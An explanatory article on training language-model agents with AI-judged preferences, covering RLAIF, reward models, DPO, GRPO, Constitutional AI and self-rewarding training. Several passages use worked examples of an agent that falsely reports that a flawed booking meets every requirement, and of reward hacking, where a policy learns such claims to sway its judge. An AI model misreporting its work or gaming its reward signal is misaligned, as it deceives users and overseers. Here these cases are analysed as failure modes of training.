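# Training LLM agents on preferences judged by AI: methods, failure modes and reliability compared with human feedback

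## What AI feedback is and why it replaced some human labels

AI feedback means training a language model on judgements made by another language model or by the model itself. It grew out of a method in which people made those judgements, and since 2022 developers have used it to replace part of the human work. The judged outputs can be single answers, such as a summary or a chat reply, or long pieces of work by an agent. An agent is a language model that acts in several steps through tools, a browser, a phone or code, and receives the results of each step.

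Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return flight from Berlin to Lisbon for the second weekend of May and a hotel within walking distance of the old town, for at most 600 euros in total. The developer runs the agent twice on a practice copy of a travel site. In the first run, the agent compares several flights, finds a hotel ten minutes from the old town and books everything for 580 euros. In the second, it books the first flight listed and a hotel beside the airport for 540 euros, then ends with a cheerful message saying that the trip meets every requirement. A second language model is given the request and the records of both runs and asked to pick the better attempt. It picks the first. The developer collects thousands of these judgments and uses them to train the agent to make attempts like the preferred ones more likely.

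This case illustrates most of the vocabulary. The model being trained is the *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible output. Training changes those probabilities. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including its observations, reasoning, actions and final state (here, what the agent actually booked). A *preference pair* is two outputs for the same input, with the preferred one marked. The second model is an *LLM judge*, a large language model prompted or trained to compare, score or accept outputs.

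A preference pair for single answers is short. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, reproduces one from a public dataset. The question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so the user should check a recent source. The human rater preferred the second answer. The label records this choice but not the reason for it, which could have been that the answer was more up to date, longer or more cautious.

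Training on such pairs usually takes three steps, described in Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, in *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer trains a model to imitate example outputs so that it can follow requests. Next, people compare outputs, and the developer uses the resulting pairs to train a *reward model*, which gives any single output a numerical score. Finally, the policy generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more probable. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It uses comparisons because, as Liu and colleagues point out, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. When an LLM judge makes the comparisons instead of people, the procedure is called *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*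 (RLAIF).

The distinction between a reward model and an LLM judge is loose. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) treats them as distinct but converging. A typical reward model outputs only a number, while a judge writes its verdict as text, often with reasons. A developer who feeds that verdict into training is in effect using the judge as a reward model.

### From people's comparisons to a model's

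In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) trace training on human preferences to 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues, which Ziegler and colleagues applied to language models in 2019. By 2022 other groups had used the method for summaries, dialogue and instruction following. Training one model this way typically took tens of thousands of human comparisons.

The name RLAIF comes from Anthropic's paper *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). In that paper, a language model compared answers for harmfulness against a short list of written principles, but the helpfulness labels still came from humans. Lee and colleagues later trained separate policies on human and AI labels to compare the two directly.

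AI feedback came into general use only when models became better judges. In his chapter on AI feedback, Lambert dates this change to the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4-class models, which could score and compare text much more reliably. He also reports that AI feedback has not fully replaced human labels, that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that people are still needed to establish the right answers.

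### Why developers made the switch

Of the reasons for using AI labels, cost is the one with figures to support it. Lee and colleagues compared the cost of having GPT-4 or a person label one pair of summaries, using list prices from September 2023. GPT-4 cost about $0.06 for two passes, each with a prompt of 830 tokens (word fragments) and a 61-token explanation. The second pass shows the same pair in reverse order, because the order of presentation can sway a judge. Google Cloud's human labelling service charged about 11 cents per 50 words, or $0.67 for the 304 words a person would have to read. Lee and colleagues therefore estimated that AI labels were over ten times cheaper. Their estimate leaves out the training of human annotators, the higher price of experts and the work of setting up the AI labelling.

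The gap has since widened. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs under a cent, a difference of at least a hundredfold. Neither ratio transfers directly to a case like the Lisbon trip, because an agent's trajectory can be many times longer than a pair of summaries, which makes both human and AI labels cost more.

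Speed matters most when developers change how they want the assistant to behave. If they decide it should stop lecturing users, for example, old human labels may reward the wrong thing, and collecting new ones takes time. With AI feedback, developers can rewrite the instructions and run the judge again, which Bai and colleagues gave as a reason for their method.

Bai and colleagues also had a longer-term aim they call scaling supervision, meaning the use of AI to help people oversee more AI output than they could read themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) says that crowdworkers struggle to keep up with responses, or fully understand them, as the responses grow in number and complexity. Bai and colleagues say the supervising model must become more capable along with the model it supervises, and must stay aligned with its developers' intentions. They concede that the approach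 automates decisions further and may make them harder to inspect.

Another reason to use AI labels is the welfare of human raters. When people compare responses to teach a model to avoid harmful text, they have to read such text, often a great deal of it. Anthropic lists this exposure first among the shortcomings of human feedback and counts reducing it as a benefit of AI labels.

Consistency is the weakest reason for using AI feedback, or at least the easiest to overrate. Human raters tire and differ from one another, while an LLM judge can apply the same instructions to every pair. But Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI preference data the reverse. Noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, whereas each new label repeats the bias, and the policy can learn it as if it were part of the task.

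An AI judge's consistency needs to be tested separately from its agreement with human raters, because a judge that gave every answer 70 out of 100 would be perfectly consistent but useless. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) demonstrates this with a small model, LLaMA-3-8B. The model scored 300 answers three times each and gave the same score every time for 97.3% of them, yet its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. This is a small single-author study of weak judges, and the answers came from a very weak model, so it provides little evidence of how often stronger models are consistent but disagree with human raters.

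### Judging with and without a known answer

The judge in the Lisbon case was a *preference judge*, meaning that it compared two attempts and chose the better one without a correct answer to check them against. A *reference-based judge* checks an output against a known correct answer. For the Lisbon trip, the developer could give this kind of judge a single trajectory and a list of the flights and hotels that satisfy the request, then ask for "accept" or "reject".

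Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, set out the difference formally. Without a reference, the reward is a function $R(q, r)$ of the query $q$ and the response $r$. With one, it is $R(q, gt, r)$, where $gt$ stands for the ground truth. The two kinds of judge also need different tests. For scoring without a reference, researchers assemble pairs in which they know the better response $r_w$ and the worse response $r_l$, and count how often the better one gets the higher score:

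$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,\,r_w,\,r_l)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[R(q,r_w) > R(q,r_l)\big]$$

Here $|D|$ is the number of pairs, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If a judge outputs only its choice, the researchers count how often it picks $r_w$. For a reference-based judge, they take single responses, each labeled correct or incorrect, and count how often the judge's verdict matches the label.

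Reference-based judging and preference judging require different skills. A judge with the answer key spends much of its effort matching answers, for instance recognising that "0.5" and "one half" are the same. Without the key, it may have to solve the problem first. A high score for reference-based judging is therefore poor evidence that the same model can judge preferences well. The outputs also mean different things. If both attempts at the trip had failed, a preference judge forced to choose would still name a winner, while an accurate reference-based judge would reject both.

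A *rubric*, a written list of criteria against which a judge scores an output, falls in between. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to get nearly checkable criteria for requests that have no single right answer. One such criterion could be "The hotel is within walking distance of the old town." A developer who has an answer key may not need a language model to apply it. Yan and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained for step-by-step reasoning, computed rewards with fixed rules, while those of Seed1.5-Thinking used a model to check answers.

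### Four meanings of "reliable"

When people call an AI judge reliable, they may mean that it agrees with human raters, that its verdicts are correct, that a policy in training cannot easily exploit it, or that training on its verdicts produces a well-behaved model. Testing each of these claims requires a different kind of study.

Agreement with people is the easiest property of an AI judge to measure. Researchers give the same items to the judge and to human raters and count how often their judgments match. They need to compare this rate with how often two people agree on those items, since a judge can hardly match raters who disagree with each other.

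Measuring a judge's correctness requires items with known answers, and a judge can agree with human raters and still be wrong. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should check first whether a response follows the instruction, then whether it is factually and logically correct, and only then consider its style. For a question about Spain's capital, the judge should therefore prefer "Barcelona", which is wrong but addresses the question, to "1+1=2", which is true but ignores it. They warn that on hard problems human raters may break this order and favour an answer because it sounds plausible or is longer.

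The same thing can happen with the trip. If hurried raters skim the two trajectories and mostly choose the airport booking because of its cheerful closing message, and the judge chooses it too, the judge will score very well in an agreement study, even though checking the hotel's address would show that the judge's choice was wrong.

Controlled tests of bias also provide evidence about correctness. Researchers change something that should not matter, such as the order or length of the answers, and check whether the verdict changes. When a judge accepts or rejects outputs, accuracy alone does not show whether it more often accepts bad outputs or rejects good ones. For example, if 40 of 100 attempts are good and a judge accepts 50, including 35 good ones, its accuracy is 80%. Its *precision*, the share of accepted outputs that are good, is 70%, and its *recall*, the share of good outputs that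 it accepts, is 87.5%. Its *false-positive rate*, the share of bad outputs that it accepts, is 15 out of 60, or 25%. If the developer trains the policy to imitate whatever the judge accepts, 30% of the training examples are failures.

The known answer can be wrong. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents that operate computers, compares judges with the human-written checking programs of earlier benchmarks. Because those programs make mistakes, it reports the result as agreement with them rather than as accuracy.

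A fixed set of test items cannot fully show how well a judge resists exploitation. During training, the policy repeatedly produces outputs and shifts towards whatever scores well, so it can find errors in the judge that ordinary outputs seldom trigger. Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit a reward model's weaknesses without any real improvement. *Reward hacking* is the usual term for raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a travel agent in training might learn to end every trajectory by claiming that it has checked all the requirements, if that claim sways the judge. To detect reward hacking, researchers train a policy against the judge and track the judge's score alongside an independent measure of quality. Theoretical work can also show how a given pattern of errors affects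 the policy.

Developers ultimately want good behaviour after training, and the other three are partly stand-ins for it. Lee and colleagues hold that one can ultimately establish a reward model's usefulness only by training a policy with it and having people evaluate the result. The evidence comes from experiments that train similar policies on AI and on human labels, from agents trained on a judge's rewards and then tested on real tasks, and from developers' accounts of the models they release. This evidence is also the hardest to interpret, because a trained model's behaviour depends on the starting model, the training tasks and the algorithm as well as on the judge. Unless an experiment holds those other factors fixed, a good result may owe little to the judge.

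## From an AI judgement to a changed model

To train on AI judgements, a developer samples two or more outputs for the same input, shows them to the judge, converts its verdict into a number and adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring outputs more likely. The three common ways to adjust the policy are to train a reward model on the verdicts, to train the policy directly on preference pairs, and to use the judge's score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

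### Reading a label off the judge

A developer can get a label from an AI judge without having it write an answer. Lee and colleagues give the judge instructions, sometimes a few solved examples, the input with two candidate outputs, and a closing string such as "Preferred Response=". They then look up the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token and rescale them to add up to 1. If "1" has a probability of 0.45 and "2" has 0.15, the label for the first output is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. This is a *soft label*, which includes some information about the judge's confidence. Searching the judge's written answer for a phrase like "the first response is better" gives the developer only a *hard label*, which shows which output won.

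Letting the judge reason before it decides takes two calls. The first generates an explanation, and the second adds that explanation to the prompt and reads off the probabilities. In Lee and colleagues' tests, reasoning often slightly improved agreement with human labels. Adding solved examples to the prompt could lower agreement, and with eight examples it fell from 77.4% to 69.8% on summaries.

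Reasoning can also distort the label. Bai and colleagues found that the judge usually says in its explanation which response is better, so the probability that follows is close to 0% or 100% and no longer a good measure of the judge's confidence. Policies trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped every probability to between 40% and 60%, which worked better than clamping to between 20% and 80%.

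The order of the outputs can also change the judge's label. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes a sample prompt with instructions to disregard the order and length of the responses and the names of the assistants. Such instructions may not remove the effect, though. Lee and colleagues found it strongest in their smallest judge, and they run every pair in both orders and average the results.

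Suppose a judge gives attempt A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when A comes second. The judge favoured whichever attempt it saw first, but the averaged label, (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, shows a weak preference for A. A judge that gave A 0.6 in both orders would produce the same label, so a developer who stores only the average can't tell the two judges apart. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) use a stricter rule when they compare finished models with GPT-4, counting a tie if its verdicts in the two orders conflict.

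### Training a reward model on the labels

To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output $y$ for an input $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

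Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from older theories of choice. The derivation assumes that a rater perceives each score with some random error and picks the output that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choices have exactly these probabilities. Random error fits noisy human labels better than the steady biases of an AI judge.

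The developer fits the reward model $r_\phi$ by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is now the model's score for the preferred output $y_w$ minus its score for the rejected output $y_l$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. The loss is small when the preferred output scores much higher. With a soft label $p$ for one output and a score gap $\Delta$ in its favour, the loss for the pair becomes

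$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$. For the label of 0.6, that means a gap of 0.405. A hard label has no such resting point, because its loss goes on falling however wide the gap becomes.

A reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero point for its scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the scores of all outputs for one input changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. The model can therefore rank two attempts at the Lisbon trip, but its scores alone don't show whether either attempt was good enough.

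Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy $\pi_\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two policies give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge, and $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of output on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

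In Lee and colleagues' version, the policy generates a complete response, which the reward model scores once. Another network predicts that score. The update makes the response's tokens more probable if the actual score is higher than the prediction and less probable if it is lower.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

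where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula shows how much depends on $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to produce attempts A and B, and the reward model has learned the gap of 0.405 from the 0.6 label. With $\beta=1$, the best policy produces A 1.5 times as often as B, which is the 60:40 split of the label. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so A gets 98% of their joint probability. Training need not reach this optimum, but a weak preference in the labels can become a near-certain choice in the policy. In this example the preference came from a judge that had picked whatever it saw first.

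### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues found that a developer can skip the reward model. Solving the last equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output. But it is the same for both outputs in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the loss for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO):

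$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each fraction is the policy's current probability for an output divided by the reference policy's. Its logarithm is positive if the output has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. Subtracting the rejected output's logarithm from the preferred output's and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the *margin* in favour of the preferred output. The function $\sigma$ turns the margin into a probability that the label is right, and the negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low.

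In one pair from the Lisbon task, the old-town booking is preferred and the airport booking is rejected. We set $\beta$ to 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues use. Before training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose training raises the preferred booking's log-ratio to +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as at the start, and lowers the rejected booking's to −3, making it about a twentieth as likely. The margin is then $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$ and the loss is 0.474. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss, even though both bookings would be less likely than before training, because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

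The size of each update also depends on the margin. The gradient of the loss raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so pairs that the policy already orders as labelled count for less. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

Now suppose the judge fell for the cheerful closing message and marked the airport booking as preferred. At the start of training, the loss is again 0.693 and the update is exactly as large as before, but it makes the airport booking more likely. If the policy has meanwhile learned the correct order from other pairs, the wrong label pushes harder than a correct one would:

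| Log-ratios (old town, airport) | Label | Margin | Loss | Weight before multiplying by $\beta$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | correct | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0 | wrong | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2, −3 | correct | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.38 |
| +2, −3 | wrong | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.62 |

This form of the loss also doesn't account for the judge's uncertainty. A label of 0.6 becomes a win and counts as much as a label of 0.99, unless the developer drops close pairs or changes the loss.

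Other training methods share this weakness, and human labels don't remove it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, notes that current algorithms rely fully on the reward signal. It gives the example of PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical reasoning carefully labelled by trained human annotators, in which about 20% of the labels are wrong.

### Using the judge's score as the reward

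Lee and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with neither a reward model nor stored pairs. During training, they show each new output to the judge and ask for a score from 1 to 10. Reading off only the likeliest score would lose information, so they take the probability $P(i\mid y,x)$ of each possible score $i$ and compute the expected score:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

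If a judge gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to a 7 and 0.3 to an 8, the weighted average score is $1.2+3.5+2.4=7.1$. Lee and colleagues then rescale this average to lie between −1 and 1 and use it as the reward. The judge has to run on every output the policy samples during training, so they used a small judge for these experiments to save computation.

A score of 7.1 means little until one knows what the policy usually gets on that task. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, handles this by sampling a group of $G$ outputs for the same input and comparing their rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. The *advantage* of output $i$ is

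$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability far in one update. If a judge gives four attempts at the trip 8, 6, 6 and 4 points, the mean is 6, the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41.

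Scores of 6.1, 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9 would give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation makes small differences count as much as large ones, so when the attempts are about equally good, the policy may be learning from the judge's noise. If all the scores are identical, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) reports that this happens especially on tasks that are too easy or too hard, and when the policy's outputs have become too alike.

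The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 outputs per question and a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04. The reward came from a model trained on answers that a rule had marked as right or wrong, so the experiments did not test AI preferences, but the formula works with any source of reward. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) applies it to trajectories in which a model calls tools to solve math problems, with a rule-based checker and no KL penalty. In this basic form of GRPO, every token in a trajectory receives the same advantage, so an agent that chose the flight well and the hotel badly gets the same advantage for both decisions.

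### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI first has a model correct its own answers, then adds an AI judge to the reward-model procedure. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, and named the list a constitution. They began with a model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless.

In the critique and revision stage, the researchers gave the model prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, the model is asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi and names an app. When told to point out what is harmful in its answer, it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer accordingly, it advises against the hacking. The researchers ran four rounds of this, drawing a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions,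 mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones removed less. Many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated, and with large models, asking for a revision without a critique made no noticeable difference. A critique therefore may not explain the revision that follows it.

In the comparison stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model then received a multiple-choice question containing both answers and one principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful answer. The probabilities it assigned to options (A) and (B) became the label. These soft labels worked much better here than hard ones, and drawing from all 16 principles produced a more robust reward model than using one principle throughout.

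The method removed human labelling of harmful answers, but people still supplied much of the data. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so 43% of its comparisons were human. People had also written the principles, the worked examples in the judge's prompts and 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and the starting model had been trained on human feedback.

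In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting models were less harmful than models trained with human harmlessness labels, at a given level of helpfulness. They also rarely dodged sensitive questions and tended to explain their objections. But part of the difference may be due to a change in the crowdworkers' instructions rather than the use of AI labels. Workers in the test were told to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one, whereas the human training labels came from earlier workers who simply chose the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded evasion.

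Models trained for too long became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts. The researchers rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusing answers, which seemed to help, judging from the samples they read.

### Rubrics and self-rewarding training

A rubric lets the judge score a single output instead of picking the better of two. For the Lisbon trip, the judge could award one point each for flights on the right weekend, a hotel within walking distance of the old town, a total cost of at most 600 euros, completed bookings, and a final message that reports them truthfully. The old-town attempt earns five points. The airport attempt earns three, because it fails on the hotel and the message. The developer can use the points as a reward, or turn the two attempts into a preference pair.

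The wording of a rubric can greatly affect how often an AI judge agrees with human raters. Yuan and colleagues used a five-point rubric that adds a point for each criterion an answer meets, starting with relevance, then covering a substantial part of the question, and ending with an expert answer that closely fits the user's question. With this prompt, their starting model ranked pairs of answers the same way as human raters 65.1% of the time. With another five-point prompt, which described the scores as separate grades to choose between, the same model agreed with the raters 26.6% of the time. Random guessing would reach 50%, so the second prompt probably led the model to give many pairs equal scores, which would count as disagreements.

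They used the rubric for *self-rewarding* training, in which the policy is its own judge. The starting point was Llama 2 70B, an openly available model from Meta. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 question-and-answer examples written by people and on 1,630 examples of judging. A model had written the reasons and scores in the judging examples, but the researchers kept only those whose ranking agreed with human raters. Each round of self-rewarding training then ran as follows:

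1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The policy wrote four answers to each.
3. The policy scored every answer three times with the rubric, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, unless their scores were equal.
5. DPO on these pairs produced the policy for the next round.

The first round of self-rewarding training used 3,964 preference pairs and the second used 6,942. After each round, GPT-4 compared the new model with the previous one. The new model won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7% after the first round, and won 47.7% and lost 12.5% after the second. The rest were ties. Over the two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4%.

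The answers also more than doubled in average length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the gain. They compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and their judgements agreed with the result, though they were assessing their own work. Gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and reasoning, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics. That paper also mentions a variant in which the model also judges its own judgements.

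Yuan and colleagues report that their model became a better judge during self-rewarding training, although those rounds added no new judging examples. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Earlier training on judging examples filtered by human rankings had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%, so most of the improvement in judging came from human data. Yuan and colleagues call their results preliminary, expect the effect to level off, and did no safety evaluation.

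Without outside information, a model that judges its own answers can become more confident in a wrong one. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified theoretical case in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model already gives it, and the reference policy is reset to the current policy each round. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy under this reward squares the answers' probabilities and rescales them. Two answers at 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31% after one round, and to about 84% and 16% after two, whether or not the more likely answer is correct. Yuan and colleagues' procedure need not behave this way, because its rubric prompt gives the model a chance to notice faults in an answer it found likely. The rubric doesn't help if the model also misses the fault when judging.

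### Why old pairs and reward models go stale

In the original form of DPO, the developer samples pairs once from the reference policy and trains on this fixed, or *offline*, dataset. Many developers save more work by reusing public pairs from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred outputs, so that it starts closer to the models that produced the data.

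Offline pairs become less useful as the policy changes. Once the travel agent hardly ever books airport hotels, training on another pair that penalizes them changes it little. The pair's DPO weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018 by the time the margin reaches 4. Meanwhile, the agent may have started making mistakes that the old pairs don't contain, such as booking the same room twice.

*DeepSeekMath* tests the difference fairly cleanly by training a small model to imitate sampled solutions that reached the right answer. One version used solutions from the starting model, and the other used solutions from the current policy. The two did about equally well on two mathematics benchmarks early in training, but later the version with fresh samples did clearly better. Both versions filtered solutions by checking the answers, so the advantage can't have come from a better judge.

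A reward model has the same problem even when the policy generates fresh outputs, because the reward model was trained on older ones. Lee and colleagues explain that its scores become less reliable as the policy's outputs grow less like that training data. Bai and colleagues used the same model to write the comparison pairs and to start reinforcement learning, which helps at least in the early phases.

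The usual fix is to repeat the labelling. *DeepSeekMath* trains the reward model further on samples from the latest policy, mixed with 10% older data to prevent forgetting, and resets the reference policy. Two such rounds improved results on both benchmarks, with most of the gain in the first round. Bai and colleagues suggest that AI feedback could fully automate this process. Self-rewarding training is a compromise because it collects new pairs once per round and keeps them fixed within the round.

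Scoring outputs directly with the judge avoids this staleness, because the judge was not trained on the policy's early outputs. Lee and colleagues suggest this is one reason direct scoring did at least as well as a trained reward model in their experiments. The judge can still be wrong about the new outputs, and the policy can learn to exploit those errors.

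## Building preference pairs from an agent's multi-step work

An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone judges the result, and a verdict on the whole trajectory doesn't show which actions made the result good or bad. Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, describe how one bad search query can bring up irrelevant evidence, mislead the agent's later reasoning and lead to a wrong answer. The later steps may have been sensible given what the agent had found, but the verdict counts against them too.

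A trajectory also contains a lot of text that the policy didn't write, such as web pages, error messages and other tool results. Training should change how the policy responds to this text, not make the policy more likely to write it.

Two chat answers to the same prompt are direct alternatives, but two attempts at an agent task soon reach different states, and then the fourth action of one is no longer an alternative to the fourth action of the other. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, formed comparisons from separately run attempts at the same tasks. They found that 79.3% of the comparisons fell within the first fifth of the trajectory, probably because the attempts had little in common after that.

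Suppose a user wants a blue waterproof jacket in size M for at most 80 euros including delivery, and an agent makes two attempts:

| Step | Attempt A | Attempt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | searches for "blue waterproof jacket" | same |
| 2 | opens a jacket priced at 72 euros | same |
| 3 | selects size M | selects size L |
| 4 | selects blue | selects blue |
| 5 | looks at customers' photos | checks the delivery cost |
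| 6 | buys | buys |

Delivery costs 5 euros, so attempt A succeeds. Attempt B fails because of the size it chose at step 3, although its step 5 was more useful than A's. What the policy learns from these attempts depends on how the developer turns them into preference pairs.

### Whole successful attempts against whole failed ones

The simplest pair consists of two complete trajectories. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses such pairs in a method called exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). The researchers first fine-tune a model on expert trajectories, then have it attempt each training task once and pair its attempt with the expert's. The environment scores both trajectories. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a program scores the purchase by comparing the product's attributes and price with the request. The higher-scoring trajectory becomes the preferred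 one, and the researchers discard pairs with equal scores.

Write a trajectory as $e$, its actions as $a_1,\dots,a_n$, and everything the agent has seen and done before action $j$ as $h_j$. The trajectory-level DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[S(e_w)-S(e_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad S(e)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_j\mid h_j)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_j\mid h_j)}$$

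where $e_w$ is the preferred trajectory and $e_l$ the rejected one. This is the ordinary DPO loss with the log-ratios summed over an agent's actions. Only tokens that the policy wrote count, including the reasoning before each action. The instruction and the tool outputs affect the loss only as part of $h_j$. Leaving the tool outputs out of the sum loses nothing, because a website's response to a given action doesn't depend on which policy took it. Its probability would be the same in the numerator and the denominator and would cancel.

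If the first two steps of the shopping attempts are identical, their terms cancel as well, and the pair doesn't train the policy on those steps. From step 3 onwards, the loss makes everything the agent did in A more likely and everything it did in B less likely. This correctly reinforces choosing size M over size L, but it also reinforces looking at photos and discourages checking the delivery cost. Choosing blue becomes more likely after M and less likely after L, and because the two pages look almost the same, these updates may largely offset each other. Over many pairs, useful actions should turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so some of this misplaced credit averages out.

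Song and colleagues tested ETO with Llama-2-7B-Chat on WebShop, on simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld) and on text-based household tasks (ALFWorld). The figures are average rewards out of 100:

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on expert trajectories | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
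| SFT with the agent's successes added | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

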